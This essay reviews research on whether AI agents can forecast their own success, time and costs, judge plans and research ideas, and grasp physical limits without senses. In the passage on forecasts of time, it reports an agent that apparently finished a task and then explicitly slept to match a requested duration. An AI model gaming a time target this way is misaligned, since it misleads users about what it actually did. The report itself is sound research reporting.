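### Whether a forecast is about the model itself

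A model can rank tasks by difficulty fairly well without any information about its own abilities, because some tasks are hard for every model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were difficult and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes.

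When one model expected to succeed and another did not, the confident model was barely more likely to do better, and even that small advantage disappeared after adjusting for differences in overall ability. Claude's forecasts matched Gemini's results about as well as they matched Claude's own. Mathematics appeared to be an exception because the reasoning models were solving the problems before making their forecasts.

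The study relied on single yes-or-no answers, which are a crude measure, and did not cover long jobs. But if the finding holds for agents, their forecasts will miss the weaknesses of their particular set-up, such as an AI café manager's losing track of its past orders.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose a task pays 10 if the agent succeeds and costs 20 if it fails, while declining costs nothing. With a chance of success *p*, the expected gain is

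10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20.

Suppose an agent gains 10 if it completes a task and loses 20 if it fails. If it estimates its chance of success at 80%, it expects to gain 4 on average. But if its true success rate on such tasks is 50%, it loses 5 on average. It should decline the task, because it needs a success rate above two thirds to come out ahead.

The same payoffs could apply to submitting finished code. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished work an average 73% chance of success, which implies an average gain of 1.9 per submission. At its actual success rate of 35%, it would lose an average of 9.5 per submission. Correcting its calibration would prevent this loss, since most estimates would fall well below the two-thirds chance needed to break even. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected estimates would be a poor guide to which submissions were worth making.

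Barkan and colleagues tested whether experience leads to better decisions. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average. A model that perfectly predicted its own success would average 50 cents per contract. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the context window, and the instructions told the model to treat a failure as a sign of overconfidence.

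Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profits stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make money, but mostly by declining more often. They became only slightly better at ranking tasks by their chance of success. A model that accepts everything gets no benefit from its ranking, so it can profit from becoming choosier even if it gets no better at telling which tasks it can do.

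All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures. Their decisions were roughly consistent with their estimates and some risk aversion, so the problem was mainly the estimates. Real contracts may be harder to choose between, because the experiment used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed.

### Forecasts of time

A language model has no internal clock and no information about how fast its hardware is running. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how many seconds they would need for 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Smaller open models tended to underestimate, and their estimates were not significantly related to the actual times. In 11 pairs of tasks where the harder-looking one was actually quicker, GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task only twice. The models'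 estimates were no better when they were asked after finishing the tasks. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken eight.

Newer models make smaller errors, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent agents to predict how long they would take on 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs without a limit.

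| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |

The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so they do indicate which jobs take longer. Sol's were fairly consistently three times the actual time, which a user could correct for. The estimates may be long because the models learned about durations from accounts of human work. But in an earlier test, Fable 5 estimated about four times longer for a human professional than for itself, so it was not simply repeating human times.

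The agents did much better at estimating how long a finished job had taken when they could see the record of their work. On 23 tasks, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other clues, it rose to 5.4, and the other two agents' errors reached about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short quiz questions.

Finishing in a requested time doesn't show that a model can forecast how long a task will take. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts could be classified, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept.

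### Forecasts of money

Providers usually charge by the token, so predicting token use comes close to predicting the bill. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models inspect 500 software problems and predict how many tokens they would use. The predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, which every model systematically underestimated. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the job itself, but those of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the job.

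Token use is easy to underestimate because an agent re-reads its growing history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty. An agent that expects ten steps but needs twenty will underestimate the reading by almost three quarters. Cost also varies by chance. The most expensive of four runs at the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and could cost up to 30 times as much.

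Forecasts made during the work still tend to be too low. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked them at each step to give a range for the remaining cost or say that the agent could no longer finish. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the ranges were more often too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

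Although these warnings came late, stopping at the first one would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a forecaster separate from the agent that updates its estimate as the run goes on. In replays, runs managed with it used 21.3% fewer tokens than runs with a fixed budget, and the same share finished.

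There is much less evidence on how well models predict what an agent will spend in the world, for example on stock or a refit. Lin and colleagues included a simulated warehouse in which the models had to forecast dollars, weeks and storage space. The models' ranges contained the true figure 17% to 50% of the time. For dollars, extrapolating from the spending so far was often as accurate as the model's estimate. One simulation is not enough to tell whether an agent could budget for a real business.

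### Comparison with people

People are often overconfident too, but few studies have measured both people and models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time were considerably worse than people at recognising the limits of their knowledge. Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Cash and colleagues in which models were about as accurate as people, or better, at predicting their success on trivia and drawing-interpretation questions. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who compared models with published results on people and found that question difficulty affected the models' calibration less than people's.

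All of this concerns short questions. Barkan's group did not compare models with humans on its coding tasks because of the expense. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias known as the planning fallacy. The agents in *AgentTime* overestimated instead, but nobody timed people on the same tasks.

### Possible causes

One explanation for overconfidence is that people write more about projects that worked than about ones they abandoned, so a model trained on their writing learns to predict success too often. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Another is that a model normally starts each job with no memory of earlier ones. The contract experiment tested this by supplying that memory, which helped some models decline bad contracts. But all the models stayed overconfident, so missing memory can't be the whole explanation.

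Models might also favour their own work. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT rated its own code 23 percentage points higher than code from other models, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident whichever model wrote the code. Using a different model to make the forecast may therefore not help much. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether the agent would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

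Training may also contribute, because if developers reward an agent only for completing tasks, a bad forecast doesn't lower its reward. Hathidara tested part of this idea with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, using recorded runs on a simulated shopping site. Training without any reward for forecasts left the AUROC at 0.56, close to the untrained model's 0.50, while adding the Brier score to the reward raised it to 0.86. Some of that gain was probably superficial, because the number of steps and the length of the output alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.80. In live runs of simulated household chores, ranking improved by only 0.05 to 0.10, although calibration improved a great deal. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

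These results show that a suitable reward can improve forecasts, but they don't show that ordinary training causes the overconfidence in larger models. The improvement may also not carry over well to other types of task. When Lin and colleagues trained small models to forecast token use on one type of task and tested them on another, the models kept only 17–36% of their original score.

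## Can the model tell a workable plan or idea from an unworkable one?

An agent usually writes a plan before it starts a job, and a fault found at that stage wastes much less work than one found halfway through. The fault can be hard to see because a plan may fail even when each part looks fine.

Suppose a traveller has $900 for a trip. The flight costs $420, three nights in a hotel cost $130 each, and three days of meals cost $40 each. Each of these fits the budget, and so does any pair of them. The flight and the hotel, for example, come to $810. But the whole trip costs

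420 + (3 × 130) + (3 × 40) = $930.

An agent that compares each booking separately with the $900 budget will approve all three, even though together they exceed it. Fixing the plan can also create a new problem. A hotel at $120 a night would bring the total to exactly $900, but if that hotel is outside the city, bus fares would put the trip over budget again.

### Early tests of planning

In automated planning, a branch of computer science, a task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the state. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, picking up a block requires that nothing is on top of it. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it and the final state meets the goal. If someone describes the task in a formal language, an ordinary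 program can step through a plan and find the first mistake, so nobody has to judge whether the plan looks sensible.

PlanBench, a benchmark from 2023, tests language models on tasks of this kind. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans reached the goal without an error. Claude 3 Opus had the best score on 600 Blocksworld problems, solving 59.3%. When the experimenters gave the actions and objects misleading names, no model solved more than 4.3%. The new names didn't change the logic of the puzzle, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly recalling similar plans, not working them out.

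TravelPlanner (2024) is closer to everyday work. An agent searches six travel databases and writes a multi-day itinerary. The itinerary must meet "hard" constraints, which the user states, and "commonsense" constraints, which the user does not. According to *TREK* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4 Turbo produced a fully acceptable plan for 0.6% of requests.

That score is so low partly because a single broken constraint fails the whole plan. TravelPlanner has eight kinds of commonsense constraint and five kinds of hard constraint. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each of the 13, and the errors were independent, it would meet all of them only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51).

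### What reasoning models can do now

The early PlanBench scores are now badly out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports results on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. A separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many tasks each system solved with ordinary names and with random strings replacing those names.

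| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu won one track of the 2023 competition, so Gemini's result is impressive. But the comparison was unequal, because the planning programs had 30 minutes on a single processor core while the language models ran on large clusters of chips. Gemini also didn't lead in every domain. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in another where LAMA solved 34.

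Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training data. But in the four domains it never recognised, its total fell only from 141 to 134, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its success.

Other models still plan badly without help. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97–99% of the problems in four PlanBench datasets, while GPT-5.4 solved 7–49%. GPT-5.4's scores rose to 90–100% when it only had to translate each problem into a formal language and a planning program found the plan. The older, smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% without a planning program, so newer models are not always better planners. Differences in how much each model reasons by default may partly explain these results.

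La Malfa's scores are less exact than Corrêa's because another language model graded the plans. The score for a dataset varied by 6.8 points on average when the same GPT-5.4 plans were graded three times. One of the other datasets, on trip planning, had a dubious answer key. It counted a travel day as a day in both cities, so GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini lost marks for counting it only in the city of departure.

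### When no plan exists

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of Corrêa's 360 tasks. Someone without a checking program would need the model to identify its own bad plans, which the test did not measure. The test awarded points only for valid plans, so it also did not measure whether a model detects that no plan is possible.

A task can be impossible even when no tool is missing. The $900 trip is an example if the prices and length of stay are fixed. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 planning tasks, ten of them unsolvable, and let the models answer that the goal was unachievable. They gave that answer in under 10% of runs on unsolvable tasks (a false continue rate above 90%) and almost never on solvable ones (a false stop rate close to zero). At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was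 fairly old. The paper also cites a result for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

The models did worse when they had to act. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a complete plan. No agent solved more than 40% when it had to carry out the steps one at a time and a single invalid action ended the run. An agent could have read the task, written the whole plan and then followed it, so acting should have been no harder. Instead, the agents changed the world far more often than they inspected it.

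A model may also give no sign that problems are becoming too hard for it. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the meaningful terms in Blocksworld problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, but the model never declined to give a plan. All the problems were solvable, so the model would have been wrong to call any of them impossible, but it might have been sensible for it to admit that it could not solve them reliably.

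### Adding a separate checker

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests a plan and separate checkers, or critics, test it. Each critic covers one aspect, such as timing or cost. If a critic finds a fault, it sends a message back and the model revises the plan. For the trip, a few lines of code could add up the prices and report that the plan is $30 over budget. This repeats until every critic accepts the plan or the process reaches its limit on rounds.

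They wanted separate checkers because GPT-4 was poor at checking its own work. In one experiment, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. It was no better at verifying colourings than at producing them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes failed to recognise a correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one. Newer models may be better at this, but the coding agents that reviewed finished work were still badly overconfident.

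If the critics are correct, any plan that gets through the loop satisfies the rules they check, but the loop may not produce such a plan. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied the method to TravelPlanner with up to ten rounds of revision. In one version, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, the plans satisfied 67.9% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 16.7% of plans satisfied all of them, and 2.8% passed every test. A better model in a better system can produce passing plans far more often. *TriFlow* (2025) used GPT-4o in a staged process with up to eight rounds of refinement, and 91.1% of its plans for 180 trips passed. Some planning programs can prove that no plan exists, but when the loop runs out of rounds, the user doesn't know whether the trip is impossible or the model failed to find a plan.

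A critic can check only what it was written to check. The Stockholm café's 120 eggs would have passed checks on budget, supplier and delivery date. To catch the problem, someone would have had to write a rule connecting eggs with stoves, which is McCarthy's qualification problem again. The travel study built its critics from the benchmark's own constraints, so they covered everything the benchmark tested, but real trips come without a complete list of constraints. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests planning for several travellers, the most common fault in the plans was missing transport within a city, about ten times as common as any other fault. A person writing critics could easily forget that transport too.

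Some qualities of a plan, such as whether the holiday would be enjoyable, have no formal test. The method could still reduce supervision considerably where the rules are clear. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model can help draft the rules and a person can correct them once. After that, the person doesn't have to check every plan against those rules.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

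In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models have a more basic limit. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

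Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles but almost none above a certain size. Near that size they also started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out a serious mistake in River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles without noticing they were unsolvable, and marked the models wrong on them. Lawsen claims that the models lost marks for correctly recognising this, but doesn't say how often it happened. It may not have happened much, since models rarely recognised unsolvable tasks in the later planning test.

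Lawsen's objection to the Tower of Hanoi results is weaker. Each move takes about ten tokens to write out, so a solution for 15 disks would need roughly 330,000, well over the models' limit of 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and the models were already failing there. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short to keep them from getting too long. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Occasional random slips are not enough to explain these failures either, since a model that got one token in 10,000 wrong would still finish the eight-disk puzzle about 77% of the time.

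Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that their aim was to test reasoning without tools. That is a fair reply if the question is how models reason, but someone who only needs the solution would use the program.

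The revised paper drops the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably moved 100 pairs across the river in a boat that held four. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs in a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still failed at around eight disks, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time.

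Shojaee and colleagues were right that the reasoning models of early 2025 lost track during long exact procedures, and that output limits were not the whole cause. But their critics correctly objected that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty and that part of the evidence came from a broken test. The stronger claim, that reasoning models can't learn to plan in general, has not held up well. Corrêa's group has since recorded such models producing valid plans of more than 200 steps.

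### Research ideas that looked good

Nobody can write a complete checker for a research idea, as they can for a puzzle whose rules are known in advance. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 language processing researchers to write ideas or review them blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how the system generated the ideas that were compared with the experts' ideas. A language model read related papers and produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, then the system removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas but slightly less feasible. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also describes models' ideas in early studies of this kind as often less feasible or less well grounded.

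The reviewers were rating proposals, so they had to guess how the experiments would turn out. A follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a model. Reviewers then scored the finished work, and the study compared those scores with the ratings the same ideas had received before they were carried out.

| Rating | Change for model ideas | Change for human ideas |
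|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four ratings. Before the experiments, reviewers scored the model's ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant when the analysis compared whole ideas. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that they ended up worse than the human ideas.

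Researchers were able to carry the ideas out, but the results were less worthwhile than the proposals had suggested, so the problem was mainly practicality, not strict feasibility. Human experts also misjudged the ideas, since they gave the inflated ratings.

One likely cause is the way the system chose its ideas. Suppose a rating is the sum of an idea's true quality and a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An idea rated two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average, and the other point is error. A system that picks the most promising of thousands of candidates will tend to pick ones with large errors in their favour. If the features that inflated the system's ratings also impress human reviewers, the reviewers' ratings will be too high as well. The study didn't test this explanation. People also choose their best-sounding ideas,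 but from far fewer candidates.

### Predicting which idea will work

A more direct test of judgement is to show a model two ideas and ask which will do better in an experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) did this with pairs of AI research ideas, such as two ways to get round a model's safety training. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than random guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. A system built for the task got 63.6% right in a test of how well it generalised.

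Other results are more favourable to ordinary models. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models chose the better of two ideas or solutions more often than chance. The results may differ partly because a worked-out solution gives a model more information than a short description of an idea. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes an agent that makes such predictions before running anything and then verifies them by experiment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models on past results to decide which experiments are worth running when there are too many to run them all.

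This is the best evidence that models can judge whether an idea will work, and it is compatible with the disappointing results of the 43 projects. An accuracy of 63.6% is useful, but it does not remove many bad ideas. Suppose that one idea in five works, and that a model picks one of two independent ideas. Both work 4% of the time, and exactly one works 32% of the time. If the model picks the right one in 63.6% of those cases, the chance that its choice works is

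0.04 + (0.32 × 0.636) ≈ 0.24.

Random choice would give 0.20. Over hundreds of experiments, the improvement could save a lot of computing time, but about three quarters of the chosen ideas would still fail.

Ranking ideas well is not enough, just as it is not enough for an agent's forecasts of its own success. A model could pick the better of two useless ideas every time, but someone deciding whether to fund a project needs an estimate of what it will achieve and cost.

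Unlike the specially trained predictors, the system that generated the research ideas also ranked proposals without having learned from the results of carrying them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists two remedies that the execution study left open. One is to train a model to predict experimental outcomes and use its predictions to score new ideas. The other is to feed the results of finished experiments back into the next round of ideas.

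## Does knowing physical limits require senses?

Suppose an agent has to arrange for a table to be moved into an upstairs room. The table is 80 cm across at its narrowest, and the doorway is 75 cm wide, so the plan will fail. To notice this, the agent needs the two measurements and the general rule that a rigid object can't pass through an opening smaller than itself. It should also check that nothing is blocking the hall. A person learns such rules partly by bumping furniture into door frames and checks the hall by looking at it, but a language model trained on text has done neither of these things.

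People who say that a machine needs senses for this kind of judgement may mean that it can't understand a word like "table" at all without them. Or they may mean only that senses would help it learn general rules about what objects do, or that it needs them to find out what is currently in the hall. The philosophical debate is mostly about understanding, while someone who wants a table moved will care more about those rules and what is in the hall.

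### Words defined by other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more characters that meant nothing to the learner. Someone who already spoke another language might eventually decipher them, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would have nowhere to start. Harnad thought the symbolic computer programs of his day were in that position, because they manipulated symbols according to their shapes and the symbols had meaning only for the people who read the output. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could mean something to the system itself.

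Harnad's proposed solution starts with the senses. A neural network learns which features of an image distinguish horses from everything else, and connects them with the word "horse". It does the same for "stripes". The system can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Only the elementary words have to be connected directly to sensory input, because the others are defined in terms of them.

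So even on Harnad's view, a description can teach a great deal about physical limits. Someone who has carried heavy boxes can read the weight of a piano and conclude that two people shouldn't try to carry it up the stairs. His argument rules out only a system in which no word is connected to the world.

A modern language model may not be a symbolic system. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's argument is aimed only at symbolic AI. John Searle's earlier Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language, was aimed at neural networks too. Harnad even relied on neural networks to connect words with objects. But he expected them to learn from images of horses, for example, rather than from sentences about horses, as a text-only model does.

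### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. In symbols,

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

where each pair (*e*, *i*) matches an expression *e* with an intent *i* that it can convey. To understand an expression is to recover *i* from *e*. Text contains only the expressions, so a system that sees nothing else has no way of learning how they pair up with intents.

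They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It can't see either island, but it is very good at statistics, and after enough listening it can predict how one islander, B, will reply to the other, A. It then cuts the cable and impersonates B. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it repeats a compliment B used to give A. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon with only a couple of sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

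When Bender and Koller gave islander A's request for help against a bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" A current model would very likely give usable advice, because its training text includes far more than two islanders' chat, such as accounts of bear attacks and instructions for making spears. Bender and Koller anticipated the argument that more text might be enough, but they considered the amount irrelevant because people always have new things to talk about and no system could memorise a reply to each of them.

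That may be a good reply about meaning, but it is a weaker argument about physical limits. A model that has learned to compare two widths doesn't have to memorise a reply for every table and doorway, and it could compare them correctly whether or not it understands "table" in the full sense. Bender and Koller themselves accept that models learn a useful reflection of meaning from text. But a model couldn't learn the length of A's sticks or the distance to the bear from any amount of earlier text, so A would have to report them.

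Bender and Koller also restrict their argument to systems trained purely on form, and they allow that other kinds of data could teach some meaning. One of their examples is a model trained on all the Java programs on a code-sharing site and then asked to run one. They argue that it should fail because program text doesn't include what the programs do. But they concede that some of that code consists of tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, so a learner able to recognise those tests would have partial grounding. Developers now commonly train models on images and on the results of running code, so the strict version of the argument doesn't apply to those models.

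### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) rejects the assumption behind these arguments, that only a being that has had the capacity to sense can think. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses or mental images. One historical model is the floating man described by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. The man comes into existence suspended in the air, unable to see anything or feel his limbs, and still knows that he exists.

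Chalmers argues that a pure thinker, one without senses, is conceivable, and that we should accept what is conceivable as possible unless we have a reason not to. The most relevant objection he considers is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and evidence that people think in sensory terms wouldn't show that every possible thinker must. He calls his case a brisk overview, and people who distrust arguments from conceivability will not find it decisive. He also doesn't claim that language models think, only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent them from thinking.

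His account of what a pure thinker would miss is more useful for practical limits. A pure thinker could do arithmetic and think about causes, laws and probabilities, but it could not fully grasp "red" or "loud", or know how to ride a bicycle. Its idea of space would be mathematical, without the part that comes from seeing and moving through it. It also couldn't think of a perceived object as "this" or "that". If it could also exchange text with people, it would gain many more concepts, such as those of water or Barack Obama, from what others wrote.

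A mathematical idea of space is enough to compare 80 cm with 75 cm, but it may be a poor basis for working out how to tilt a table around a landing, which furniture movers do largely by feel. A thinker without senses also can't think "this doorway". This is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because a plan has to work for one particular doorway, and the thinker can identify it only from somebody else's description.

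Chalmers also doubts that senses improve thinking much in language models. The text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that also processed images usually got equal or very similar results on standardised tests such as law school exams. He would expect a sufficiently powerful text-only model trained on text translations of all the images to do about as well on tasks posed in text as a model trained on the images themselves. But this assumes that the text contains the same information as the images. Nobody has written down everything that a video of a house move contains, so in practice a model that learns from video may have information that a text-only model lacks.

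### The case for learning from video

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has been making that argument for years. In a 2022 essay that Chalmers quotes, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that the common sense of language models is only "skin deep". LeCun has since supported the point with an estimate of how much data a child receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in

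16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. Reading that text would take a person hundreds of thousands of years.

The comparison shows that vision delivers a lot of data quickly, but not how much of that data is useful. Each moment of video mostly repeats the one before, whereas writers tend to leave out what is obvious. That omission also supports LeCun's argument, because writers consider much of everyday physics too obvious to mention.

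He proposes training a system to predict what will happen next. Such a system, called a world model, takes the current state *s* and an action *a* and predicts the next state:

*s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*).

To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks one whose predicted result is close to the goal. If no sequence gets close, the goal is probably infeasible. LeCun's designs predict a summary of the next scene rather than every pixel, because details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and rarely matter.

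Meta, where LeCun then worked, released a system of this kind called V-JEPA 2 in 2025. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then make robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories it had no data from. This is good evidence that video teaches something useful about physical action, since so little robot data was enough. But the tasks were short, and the experiment didn't test whether a language model could learn the same limits from text.

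Some philosophers want more than a better physics model. Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, locate common sense in how people act in a world they share with others. In a game such as chess, the goal is precise and the factors that could matter are fixed in advance, but in ordinary life neither is true. They connect common sense with practical wisdom, meaning good judgement about how to act and live. This bears on what is practical, because whether it is worth taking a door off its hinges to get a table through depends on who wants the table and why. However, they don't require a machine to work internally as a person does, only to perform the same activities with the same intelligence, which experiments can test at least in part.

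### What models learn about the senses from text

In an encouraging early experiment from 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples connecting words with positions in a simple grid or with colour values, then tested them on related words that weren't in the examples. A model shown what "left" refers to in the grid, for instance, should be able to work out "right". The largest model, a version of GPT-3, could often do this. Chalmers cites work by Pavlick and colleagues as evidence that models trained on text arrange colours and directions in nearly the same way as models that have also learned from images. If so, a text-only model already represents fairly accurately how colours and directions relate to one another, and a few examples can show it which actual colours and directions its words refer to.

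A much larger comparison was less favourable. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct connection with the body. Others measured how much people experience a thing through a particular sense or through actions of a particular body part.

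For each model and scale, they compared how closely the model agreed with individual people with how closely people agreed with each other. The table shows how often they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less closely than people did.

| Type of scale | Example | Model did not fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | How exciting is "flower"? | 16 of 28 comparisons |
| Sensory | How much do you experience a flower by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
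| Motor | How much do you experience a flower through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

All six good results on the sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether the models with image training had improved most on scales related to vision. Across the 18 scales, how strongly a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM, which had learned only from text.

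This suggests that images helped, perhaps with touch as well as sight, since touch is among the scales most closely related to vision. But GPT-4 and Gemini differed from the older models in other ways, and the companies have published little about the training. Xu and colleagues call this part of the study a pilot, and it can't separate the effect of images from the effects of the other differences.

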